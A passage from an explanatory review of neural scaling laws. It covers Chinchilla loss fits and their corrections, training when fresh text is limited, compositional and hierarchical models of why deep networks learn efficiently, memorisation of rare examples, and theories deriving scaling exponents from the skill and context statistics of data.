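| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |

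The first tenfold increase in data lowers the loss by 0.20, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from 8.0% to 9.8%. The second lowers it by only 0.09, and this model's loss would not fall below 2.17 however much text it was trained on. Increasing size and data tenfold together lowers the loss by 0.40, but training compute is roughly 6ND, so this takes a hundred times as much compute.

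The correction matters most for forecasts about much larger datasets. When training data grows from 20 to 200 billion tokens, the predicted drop in loss is 0.23 with the original constants and 0.20 with the corrected ones. From 2 to 20 trillion tokens, it is 0.062 with the original constants, more than 60% larger than the corrected 0.038.

Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but this ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Kim, Kotha and colleagues report in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) that developers now train some small models on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run.

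### Why learning curves cross

A scaling law describes one family of models, so to choose between two methods we need the curves of both, and these can cross. For example, with invented numbers, a simple method with hand-designed features might have an error of 0.20 + n^(−0.5) after n examples, and a network 0.05 + 3n^(−0.3).

| Examples | Simple method | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.232 | 0.428 |
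| 10,000 | 0.210 | 0.239 |
| 18,500 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 100,000 | 0.203 | 0.145 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.201 | 0.098 |

The simple method learns faster, but its error can never fall below 0.20, for instance because its features leave out information that the answer depends on. The network does badly at first, but its error can keep falling toward 0.05. It overtakes the simple method at about 18,500 examples, so somebody who tested both on 1,000 examples would pick the simple method, even if they later had enough data for the network to do better.

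The break-even point is very sensitive to these numbers. If pretraining halved the network's starting handicap, from 3 to 1.5, the curves would cross near 1,200 examples. If better features lowered the simple method's floor from 0.20 to 0.10, the curves would cross near 785,000 examples. If both methods had the same floor, the simple method would stay ahead at any realistic amount of data.

Real curves have behaved this way. The vision transformer, for example, overtook convolutional networks only when trained on far more images. In the translation experiments of Hestness and colleagues, the error of fixed-size networks fell quickly and then leveled off, with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. When the networks grew with the data, error fell more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.13, but kept falling for longer.

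This complicates a suggestion by Hestness and colleagues that researchers could compare designs on small datasets and then scale up the better one. That works if the curves are parallel, as theirs were. It can fail when one method has more knowledge built in than the other, as is usual when a network is compared with a hand-built system. Researchers have to measure where the curves cross on a given task, such as forecasting sales.

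### What the laws leave out

The laws predict average loss, but the same fall in loss can have very different effects on different skills. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two models of 1.4 billion parameters with losses of 3.347 and 3.317. The model with the lower loss scored 10.2 points higher on a test of yes-or-no questions and 2.2 points higher on a science test. It did better on six of eight measures. The 0.03 fall in loss alone would not have been enough to predict this pattern.

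The constants also depend on the setting. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of web text, assuming equal exponents for model size and data, and got about 0.353 for both. Lavie, Levi and Kahn warn in their review for physicists, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), that scaling "laws" are not like physical laws. The exponents can change with how the data is prepared and whether the network learns its own features, and the power-law form itself may be an artefact of fitting too rigid a formula.

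Some evidence supports that last worry. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted 245 of the Chinchilla data points with the standard formula, a kernel method and a small neural network. The formula fitted worse than the two more flexible methods. But the neural network's fit implied roughly the same split of compute between model size and data, so that split seems more secure than the exact equation.

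The fitting methods also have problems. One of the three methods from 2022 fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget and takes the model size at its lowest point as the best. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) shows that this gives biased answers when the true curve is lopsided or when the tested sizes are not centred on the minimum. Fitting the whole formula directly avoids the parabola but can be numerically unstable. The model sizes are also in some doubt. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recalculated them from the published dimensions with a standard formula, and got 152 million parameters for one model that the original paper lists at 163 million.

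Within the range tested, more data and larger networks still lower the loss by predictable amounts. But forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond that range are much less certain than a single fitted line makes them appear.

### When fresh text runs out

The Chinchilla formula also assumes that the model trains on each token once. That assumption is getting harder to meet because the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold, according to figures that Kim and colleagues cite. A developer with more compute than text can train on the same text for several passes, called epochs.

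*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* proposed a formula for what repetition is worth. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass, the effective amount of data is

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

where R* is a fitted constant. As *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, the first few repeats count almost as much as fresh text, and later ones add less and less. In this formula, though, repetition never does harm. When Kim and colleagues trained a model of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, too many epochs made the loss rise again through overfitting. The 2023 study had acknowledged such cases but removed most of them before fitting.

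Making the model larger did not solve the problem either. With the usual settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million, even after the researchers had tuned the number of epochs for each. What helped was much stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation (any technique that discourages overfitting). Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

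w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

The best λ for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times the common setting of 0.1. With this change, larger models did better again. The fitted loss curve for 200 million tokens was 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters, which implies a loss of about 3.43 for an infinitely large model trained this way.

Kim and colleagues did better still with an ensemble, training several models of 300 million parameters from different random starts and averaging their outputs. Three models together beat 3.43, and the estimated limit for infinitely many was 3.34. Training each model for more epochs with less weight decay lowered the estimated limit to 3.27. These settings made the individual models overfit more, but may also have led them to learn different patterns from one another.

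Their best recipe increased both the number of models and the size of each. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. Running many models takes a lot of compute, so they also trained a single model of 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight, a technique called distillation. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

These limits are extrapolated from a few model sizes, and the experiments were small. Chinchilla was trained on 7,000 times more text than the main experiments used. Kim and colleagues repeated their tests with larger datasets and expect the savings to persist, but nobody has shown this at the scale of a commercial model.

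Xu and colleagues confirmed the importance of weight decay and used it to re-examine earlier reports that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, beat ordinary next-token models when text is limited. With 100 million tokens and the usual weight decay of 0.1, the ordinary model had a loss of 3.88 and the diffusion model 3.60. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model's loss was 3.42 and the diffusion model's was at most 3.48. The two are therefore about equal, and most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage came from poor tuning of the ordinary model.

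Hiding tokens still helped a little. When Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on both the clean text and a copy with randomly hidden tokens, loss fell by a further 0.006 for the smallest model and about 0.03 for the two largest. They estimate that this gain is equivalent to having 1.3 times as much unique text. Training this way also takes more compute, since the model processes each passage twice.

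Their experiments also revealed a flaw in the Chinchilla formula. For two amounts of text, D₁ and D₂, the formula gives a difference in loss of B/D₁^b − B/D₂^b, regardless of the model's size. In fact the difference grew with model size, so a shortage of text raised the loss of large models more than that of small ones. A formula in which the effect of data depends on model size fitted these results much better, and it also fitted those of Kim and colleagues better.

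Even with plenty of compute, the best training settings may take too long to run. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 3 billion unique tokens and found that batch size, the number of examples in each training step, strongly affects how much a model gains from repeating data. The settings with the lowest loss could need a prohibitive number of steps. Each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a developer cannot save time by buying more chips to run the steps in parallel.

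## Why can deep networks learn tasks with so many sources of variation?

Scaling laws describe how fast error falls as data grows, but not why it falls fast enough to be useful. Classical statistics suggests that it should fall far too slowly. Suppose that the right answer depends on d numbers, such as the brightness of d pixels, and that all anyone knows about this dependence is that it is smooth. A function has smoothness s if, roughly, its first s derivatives exist and stay bounded. For the hardest such function, even the best possible method has a squared error that shrinks only in proportion to

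n^(−2s/(2s+d))

where n is the number of training examples. This limit applies to every method, including neural networks.

With s = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.4 times as much data when there is a single variable. When d = 100, the exponent is −4/104, or −1/26, so halving the error takes 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times as much data. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. Smoothness only lets a learner draw conclusions about inputs close to the examples it has seen, and in many dimensions almost no inputs are close to an example. Ten evenly spaced examples cover one variable in steps of a tenth, but covering a hundred variables equally finely takes 10¹⁰⁰ examples.

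Image networks do much better than this. In the experiments of Hestness and colleagues, halving their error took about nine times as much data. The measures of error differ, but that can hardly explain the gap between nine and 67 million. Photographs vary in fewer ways than they have pixels, but that isn't enough to explain the gap either. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the images in ImageNet have an effective dimension of about 50. With d = 50 and s = 2, halving the error would still take about 11,600 times as much data. Kernel methods can also exploit smoothness and low dimension, so these properties would not explain why deep networks often beat them. The tasks must have some further structure.

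### Functions made of small steps

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, studied functions that a chain of simpler functions can compute:

f = g_q ∘ … ∘ g₁ ∘ g₀

Each simpler function takes only a few inputs. A knockout tournament between a hundred players has this form, since the winner depends on all of them but each match involves only two.

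If every step takes at most t variables and has smoothness s of at least 1, the squared error of a suitable network shrinks in proportion to n^(−2s/(2s+t)), apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent no longer depends on d, the total number of inputs. With s = 2 and t = 2, the exponent is −2/3, so halving the squared error takes about 2.8 (2^1.5) times as much data.

The step that is slowest to learn determines how quickly the error falls as data is added. Adding up a hundred numbers doesn't slow learning, even though it takes a hundred inputs, because addition is perfectly smooth. But if the chain ends with a square root, which is infinitely steep at zero, halving the error can take four times as much data instead of 2.8 times. The theorem does not cover steps with sudden jumps, which decision trees handle easily.

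The theorem also requires that most of the network's weights be zero and that the number of nonzero weights grow at a particular rate. In the example with s = t = 2, a million training examples would mean about 1,400 nonzero weights, up to a constant factor. The 2012 ImageNet winner, trained on a similar number of pictures, had 60 million weights. The theorem also assumes that the noise in the answers follows a bell curve. Most importantly, training has to end close to the lowest training error that any such network could reach. Schmidt-Hieber left open whether gradient descent achieves this.

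The rate also leaves out constants, which may be large. Schmidt-Hieber suggests that this could be why deep learning beats other methods only on large samples.

He also proved that wavelet estimators, an established method, cannot exploit composition. They describe a function as a weighted sum of ripple-shaped pieces that the statistician chooses in advance. Suppose the answer depends only on the sum of 100 inputs, through a function of smoothness 1. A suitable network then needs about 2.8 times as much data to halve its error, again ignoring logarithmic factors. A wavelet estimator needs at least 2⁵¹ (more than two quadrillion) times as much.

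Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove that every function a computer can compute efficiently is compositional. They translate the computation into a circuit of simple gates, each with only a few inputs, which a deep network can copy layer by layer. To approximate a smooth compositional function of 100 variables to within 0.1, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ weights and a deep one about 10,000, ignoring constants.

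But a network that can represent a function may still be unable to learn it from examples. Encryption also consists of small steps that a computer can carry out quickly, yet it is designed so that nobody can work out the key from examples. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 theorem about one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, as most cryptography assumes, then no efficient algorithm can learn all small circuits from examples. Composition therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because gradient descent must also have some way of finding the steps.

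### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta and colleagues designed an artificial task to study how networks find the steps. In the Random Hierarchy Model, a simple version of which uses pairs, the computer generates each example as follows:

1. It picks a class, which will be the right answer.
2. It replaces the class with a pair of high-level symbols. Each class has m alternative pairs, and the computer picks one at random.
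3. It replaces each of these symbols with a pair of lower-level symbols, again choosing among m alternatives.
4. It continues until it has done this L times. The network receives only the bottom row, which has d = 2^L symbols, and the class.

The replacement rules are drawn at random once and then stay fixed. No pair can stand for two different symbols, so the bottom row always determines the class. Pairs that stand for the same symbol are synonyms, like "big dog" and "large hound". In a picture, the class might be "portrait", the high-level symbols might be a face and a background, and the lowest-level symbols might be edges.

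The researchers trained deep networks on tasks of many sizes and recorded how many examples the networks needed to get their error below a tenth of random guessing's. For a task with C classes, they needed about C·m^L examples. The table applies this formula to a task with eight classes, eight symbols at each level and eight alternatives for each symbol.

| Levels | Input length | Possible inputs | Examples a deep network needs |
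|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 281 trillion | 32,768 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 262,144 |

Each extra level squares the number of possible inputs but multiplies the number of examples needed by only eight. With three levels, 192 rules generate all 16.8 million inputs, so a learner that discovers the rules has far less to learn than one that treats each input as new.

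### Finding synonyms by counting

A learner can discover the lowest rules by counting. For a pair μ at a given position, it counts how often each class α occurs:

Pr(α | μ) = N(μ, α) / N(μ)

Here N(μ) is the number of examples with that pair in that position, and N(μ, α) is the number of those in class α. Synonyms have exactly the same class probabilities, because the class affects the pair only through the symbol that both synonyms stand for. Pairs with different meanings almost always have slightly different probabilities, because random rules make some pairs more common in some classes. A learner that has grouped the synonyms can replace each pair with a single symbol, which halves the length of the input. It then repeats these steps on the shorter string until only the class is left.

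The formula C·m^L comes from asking when these differences become visible. Let v be the number of symbols at each level, so that there are mv different pairs at the bottom. A class can lead to a pair at a given position through m^L sequences of choices, or m^L/(mv) per pair on average. This number varies randomly from pair to pair, by a relative amount of about

√(mv / m^L)

With P training examples, about P/(Cmv) combine a particular pair with a particular class, so chance alone causes relative errors of about

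√(Cmv / P)

The differences become distinguishable from the errors once P reaches C·m^L. In the three-level task, for example, both averages equal 8 when P is 4,096.

Training a neural network by gradient descent has much the same effect as counting. Cagnetta and colleagues proved this for a simplified network that receives a single pair. The first training step changes the weights for that pair by an amount that depends only on how often the pair occurs with each class. With enough data, the weights for synonyms therefore change by the same amount, and the network comes to represent synonyms in the same way.

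The researchers then tested whether full networks also group synonyms. They swapped pairs in the input for random synonyms and measured how much each layer's output changed, compared with how much it differed between two unrelated inputs. Once the network had enough training data, the output hardly changed from the second layer on. Swapping synonyms one level higher made little difference from the third layer on, and the pattern continued for higher levels. This insensitivity appeared at about C·m^L training examples, which is also when the networks learned the task.

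A two-layer network has no later layers to combine the grouped symbols and group them again. In experiments with two-level tasks, such networks needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with input length.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) have since proved the claim about deep networks in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. Gradient descent can train a deep convolutional network on this task with roughly m^L examples, apart from smaller factors. Their method trains one layer at a time from the bottom up, and each layer learns to predict the class from a single group of symbols. The designer must know how many symbols form a group. Developers usually train all layers at once and don't know the group size, so the proof doesn't describe ordinary training. The claim that shallow networks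 need exponentially many examples still rests on experiments and informal arguments.

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a similar result for a different kind of hierarchy and for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Training again proceeds layer by layer, and the proof assumes that the labels are fine-grained and diverse.

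All these results require low-level parts to give some hint of the answer. Cagnetta and colleagues removed the hints by choosing rules under which every pair is equally common in every class. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, especially with larger vocabularies, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The simplest such task is Bengio and LeCun's parity problem. A chain of two-bit steps computes whether the number of ones is odd, but no single bit gives any information about the answer. Real tasks usually contain hints. For example, whiskers make it more likely, though not certain, that a picture shows a cat.

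### When a fixed similarity measure is enough

The networks also had to learn features. Cagnetta and colleagues trained some deep networks in the lazy regime, where the weights stay so close to their random starting values that the network forms no new features. These networks were subject to the curse of dimensionality even when their layers matched the levels of the task. A very wide lazy network is nearly equivalent to a kernel method, since its design fixes the similarity it assigns to any two inputs.

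Yet on some image datasets, kernel methods do almost as well as networks. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, explain this with a model in which the input has d dimensions but the answer depends on only d₀ directions within them. The inputs also vary more along the relevant directions than along the others, and r² is the ratio of the two variances. What matters for a kernel method is then the effective dimension:

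d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

To learn a polynomial of degree k, the kernel method needs roughly d_eff^k examples.

Suppose an estate agent estimates a house's price from the prices of the most similar houses on file. This works if the houses differ mainly in size and location, which largely determine the price. But if the file also records a thousand irrelevant details, such as the colour of every door, two houses of equal value will look about as different as any other two.

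In one set of simulations, Ghorbani and colleagues used inputs with 1,024 dimensions, of which 16 mattered. If all directions vary equally, the effective dimension is 1,024 and, ignoring constant factors, learning a cubic function takes on the order of a billion examples. If the relevant directions have 64 times the variance of the others, the effective dimension is 16 and about 4,000 examples are enough.

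A network can instead turn its first-layer weights toward the relevant directions. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that the number of units it needs then depends on d₀, however much the irrelevant directions vary. Their proof does not cover whether training finds such a network. In their simulations, error rose for both trained networks and the kernel method as the relevant directions stood out less, but it rose more slowly for the networks.

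The researchers tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. On the original pictures, a two-layer network and the matching kernel methods were about equally accurate. Most of the pixel variation in these pictures comes from coarse shapes, which also show whether the item is a shoe or a shirt. They then added random noise to the fine detail of the training and test pictures, so that the pictures varied more in ways that don't help identify the item. Accuracy fell for every method, but much faster for the kernel methods than for the network.

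They also did the opposite, replacing the coarse part of each picture with noise and keeping the fine detail. The kernel methods again lost accuracy much faster, both on Fashion-MNIST and in a comparison with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

These experiments are good evidence for the value of learned features, because each kernel method had the same basic design as the network it was compared with. But a network needs only one hidden layer to pick out a few relevant directions, so the benefit of depth needs a separate explanation, such as the Random Hierarchy Model.

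### How networks learn to ignore nuisance variation

In the Random Hierarchy Model, the choice among synonyms is nuisance variation, since it changes the input but never the class. With three levels, each input involves seven such choices, so a class in the example task has 8⁷ (about 2.1 million) versions. A deep network learns to recognise them all from about 512 examples per class. It learns from the labels alone which differences to ignore, because inputs that occur equally often with each class receive the same weight updates.

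This only works if the training labels show that a difference is irrelevant. If every wolf in a photo collection stands in snow and no dog does, then snow helps distinguish wolves from dogs in that collection, and nothing in the labels teaches a network to ignore it.

Networks also sometimes fail to ignore plainly irrelevant differences. In 2017, researchers at Kyushu University found that changing a single pixel could make a network misidentify an object, for example by labeling a taxi a dog, as Communications of the ACM reported. The same article describes an older, more general theory by Naftali Tishby of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He believed that a network first finds useful connections during training, then enters a compression phase in which it learns to disregard irrelevant parts of the input. An independent team did not consistently find this phase, yet the networks still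 did well on new data, so good performance does not require this kind of compression.

Convolution gives the network some help before training starts. Danhofer and colleagues argue that this is more because each filter covers only a small patch, which makes the network compute in small steps, than because the network applies the same filters everywhere, which is the usual explanation. The Random Hierarchy Model partly supports them. In a simplified analysis, using the same weights at every position did not reduce the number of examples needed, because it weakened the useful signal and the chance errors by the same factor. Deep networks without convolution learned the task from a similar number of examples.

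But the model is a poor test of what shared filters contribute, because its parts never move. The first pair always occupies the first two positions, whereas a cat can appear anywhere in a photograph. Shared filters should matter more for real pictures, which would fit with the fact that the vision transformer needed far more pictures to catch up with convolutional networks.

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples so that the network learns to be invariant to the alterations. If T is an alteration such as darkening a picture, the training loss for an example x with answer y becomes the average of ℓ(f(T(x); w), y) over many choices of T. To minimize this loss, the network must give the right answer for every version. In the Random Hierarchy Model, for example, swapping pairs for their synonyms would produce new, correctly labelled examples and show directly which pairs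 are synonyms.

To do this, however, the engineer must already know which changes are harmless. It is easy to darken a photograph of a chair, but nobody has a formula that turns it into a photograph of a different chair. A wrong guess can also teach the network something false. A picture of a cat can be turned upside down and keep its label, but a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so keeping its label would teach the network to confuse the two digits.

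### Do natural data have this structure?

The argument from hierarchy explains the success of deep networks only if real images and texts are hierarchical in the required way. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often assume this but have rarely measured it. Linguists have good evidence that grammar is roughly hierarchical, though it is less clear how much of a text's meaning follows the same structure. For images, hierarchy is mostly a plausible hypothesis.

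They tested it with diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from data. The researchers added noise to a text or picture, had the model remove it, and compared the result with the original. If a text is hierarchical, hiding a few words should cause only small, separate changes, such as swapping one synonym for another. At a certain level of noise, the model can no longer recover the higher-level content, so whole passages should change together. With even more noise, the changes should become less connected again. In a Random Hierarchy Model with nine levels, the blocks that changed together were largest when the researchers hid about 30% of the symbols.

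Sclocchi and colleagues found a similar peak in Wikipedia text and in ImageNet pictures. This is evidence of hierarchy, but the agreement for pictures was only qualitative. We also can't tell from a peak alone how many levels the data have or how many synonyms each part has, and the predicted number of training examples depends on both.

Cagnetta and colleagues made such a prediction for CIFAR-10 by guessing these numbers. With ten classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, the formula gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This is weak support because the range is wide and the inputs are guesses. With four levels, the formula would give about 6,000 to 500,000.

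The model also leaves out several kinds of variability. All synonyms are equally common, so there are no rare subgroups. Every label is correct and the input always determines the answer, so there is no label noise or irreducible error. No pair is ambiguous, whereas in English a "light bag" may be pale or easy to carry. The model therefore explains how a network can handle a vast amount of nuisance variation, but not how it handles heterogeneity or noise.

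The Random Hierarchy Model's learning curves also differ in shape from those of real networks. Its error stays near the level of guessing and then drops sharply around C·m^L examples, while real networks improve gradually over a wide range of dataset sizes. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that if some features were more common than others, learning might involve several thresholds instead of one. For text, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponents of the gradual curves from measured statistics, without an artificial hierarchy.

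## Why does more data keep helping?

Unlike networks in the Random Hierarchy Model, real networks keep improving gradually as their datasets grow. One explanation is that real data contain many rare cases, so a larger dataset includes some that a smaller one missed.

### Rare cases and memorisation

Suppose someone is learning to name birds from labelled photographs. Hundreds of pictures show robins, but only one shows a bittern, standing among reeds. She can't learn anything about bitterns from the other pictures, so she can only memorise the label for that one.

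Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that what a learner gains by memorising such a single example depends on how common the example's subgroup is. Suppose one of n training photographs of birds shows a bittern in reeds. If such pictures make up about one in n of all bird photographs, memorising this one lowers the error on future photographs by something like 1/n. If they are a hundred times rarer, memorising it gains almost nothing. The learner can't tell from a single picture which is the case, so it has to memorise both kinds.

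Feldman measures how strongly a learner memorises example i by comparing training runs with and without it:

mem(i) = Pr(correct on i after training with i) − Pr(correct on i after training without i)

He then proves a lower bound on the cost of not memorising:

error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once. If p is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup, then

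τ = E[p²(1 − p)^(n−1)] / E[p(1 − p)^(n−1)]

Feldman gives an example with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups. The subgroup frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subgroups, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that guesses on these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

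The best possible error is this high because new cases often come from subgroups missing from the training data. In Feldman's example, this happens about 17% of the time, and even the best learner can then only guess. With 100,000 training examples, the calculated rate falls to about 12%. More data keeps helping as long as there are subgroups left to discover.

The argument also assumes that memorising one example helps with others from the same subgroup. Feldman shows that this holds for linear classifiers in high dimensions when the subgroups are different enough from one another, and he expects it to hold for deep networks.

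### Do networks gain from memorising?

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on images. Measuring memorisation directly would take millions of training runs, so they instead trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks per dataset, each on a random 70% of the images. They then compared the networks trained with a given image to those trained without it.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of images at random.

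Feldman and Zhang also looked for memorised training images that each made the network at least 15 percentage points more likely to classify a particular test image correctly. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 categories, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images helped | Share of test set | Helped by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |
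| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |

The low figures for MNIST fit the theory, since handwritten digits vary little and the dataset has many examples of each.

On CIFAR-100, the researchers then removed the training images in these pairs. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of that fall came from the 888 test images, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Memorising a rare image therefore helped mainly with the few test images that resembled it, as Feldman's theory predicts.

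Some of this benefit comes from how people collected the data. The strongest influences were almost always between pairs of near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of those pairs looked alike but came from different sets of photographs.

Further evidence comes from training with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the result. Feldman cites a model whose accuracy fell under such training from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, whose photographs of house numbers are more varied. Privacy methods also add noise, however, so reduced memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

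Memorised examples may also help beyond their own subgroup. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a network can combine what it has memorised from different rare examples, much as someone who has seen one bittern and one flooded field might recognise a bittern in a flooded field. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* says it is unclear how well theoretical results on the need for memorisation carry over to more typical datasets.

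### Skills learned in order of frequency

Feldman's theory explains why more data helps, but not why the loss should follow a power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive one by treating skills much as Feldman treats subgroups. They suppose that predicting text takes a long list of separate skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers or recalling a fact, and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. The k-th most common skill is needed for a share of predictions

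p_k ∝ k^(−(a+1))

where a is a positive constant. A network that has learned the n most common skills still does badly on predictions that need a rarer one. These make up a share of

p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ∝ n^(−a)

If every missing skill adds the same loss when it is needed, the reducible loss (the part above the irreducible error) is also proportional to n^(−a).

Now suppose that learning a skill takes a fixed number T of relevant examples. In a dataset of D examples, skill k is useful about D·p_k times, so the rarest skill the network can learn is the one for which D·p_n = T. This gives n ∝ D^(1/(a+1)), and therefore

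reducible loss ∝ D^(−a/(a+1))

With a = 0.4, ten times as much data lets the network learn about five times as many skills and cuts the reducible loss by 48%. A network may learn each skill suddenly, but its average loss over thousands of skills falls smoothly.

Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial task made of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to compute whether three particular bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks were much more common than others, with a = 0.4. The networks learned the common subtasks first and learned each subtask fairly abruptly, while the average loss fell roughly as a power law.

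The evidence from real text is weaker. In the Pythia family of language models, the loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083. If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, this exponent equals a, so the frequency of skills should fall with rank with an exponent of −1.083. To check this, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped those with similar training gradients. One group consisted of numbers that continued a sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of about −1.24. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the prediction but also with many others.

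On most tokens, the loss fell gradually as models grew, rather than in one step. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these tokens takes several skills at once, but acknowledge that learning may be a smooth process that doesn't involve separate skills.

The theory also implies that loss falls more slowly with data than with model size, since a/(a+1) is always smaller than a. But in both the fit by Kaplan and colleagues and the corrected Chinchilla formula, loss falls faster with data. One possible reason is that larger networks learn more from each example, which the theory leaves out.

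### More text makes more context useful

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta et al.) attributes the gains from more text to the model learning to use context from further back. In most text, the link between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows. For example, a girl's name at the start of a story makes the word "she" only a little more likely forty tokens later. A model needs a lot of text to tell such a weak link from a coincidence.

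The theory relies on two properties of the text. One is how much extra context helps. Let H_n be the conditional entropy of the next token, which is the loss of the best possible predictor that sees only the previous n tokens. The researchers assume that it approaches its limit H_∞ as a power law:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−g)

The other is how quickly links weaken with distance. For any two tokens u and v, the researchers compare how often v appears n places after u with how often this would happen if the two were unrelated:

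C_uv(n) = Pr(u, with v n places later) − Pr(u)·Pr(v)

These numbers form a large table, and its largest singular value measures the strength of the strongest pattern in it. The researchers assume that this value is proportional to n^(−b).

The exponent for data then follows in three steps:

1. In a text of D tokens, chance produces errors of about 1/√D in the table.
2. Links at distance n stand out from chance only if n^(−b) is larger than about 1/√D. The longest useful context is therefore n* ∝ D^(1/(2b)).
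3. A model that makes good use of n* tokens has a loss close to the entropy at that length. Its reducible loss is therefore proportional to (n*)^(−g), which equals D^(−g/(2b)).

The last step assumes that the model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. If it learns this more slowly than D^(−g/(2b)), the slower rate determines the overall loss. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this slower learning from kernel methods and shallow networks, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. The assumption held for deep networks on contexts of up to 12 tokens, where they could check it.

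The researchers tested the theory on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They found b by counting pairs of tokens. There are too many possible contexts to find g by counting, so they estimated it from how the loss of trained models fell as the models saw more context. Different kinds of model gave similar values, which suggests that g is a property of the text. They then trained transformers on growing amounts of each text and measured how quickly the loss fell.

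| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of next-token entropy, g | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Decay of links between tokens, b | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent, g/(2b) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Exponent measured in trained models | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Increase in text that halves the reducible loss | 42 times | 136 times |

The 95% intervals for the measured exponents come from the first eight points on each learning curve and lie within the predicted ranges. When the researchers included four larger TinyStories datasets, the interval fell to 0.149–0.175. They expect the prediction to fail once the useful context approaches the longest context the model can process.

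The last row follows from the predicted exponent, since halving the loss takes 2^(2b/g) times as much text. To halve the loss on TinyStories, the useful context has to become about 8.4 times longer. Wikipedia takes more text because extra context helps less there and the links fade slightly faster. The Wikipedia figure of 136 is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 65 to about 390 within the stated error, while the range for TinyStories is 33 to 56.

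The theory also predicts that the learning curves for all context lengths should coincide when D is measured in units of n^(2b) and the loss in units of n^(−g). They did on both datasets, and in most cases the match became visibly worse when the researchers used values of b outside the measured range. The exception was a Llama-type model on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with b around 0.65, although its overall exponent still agreed with the prediction.

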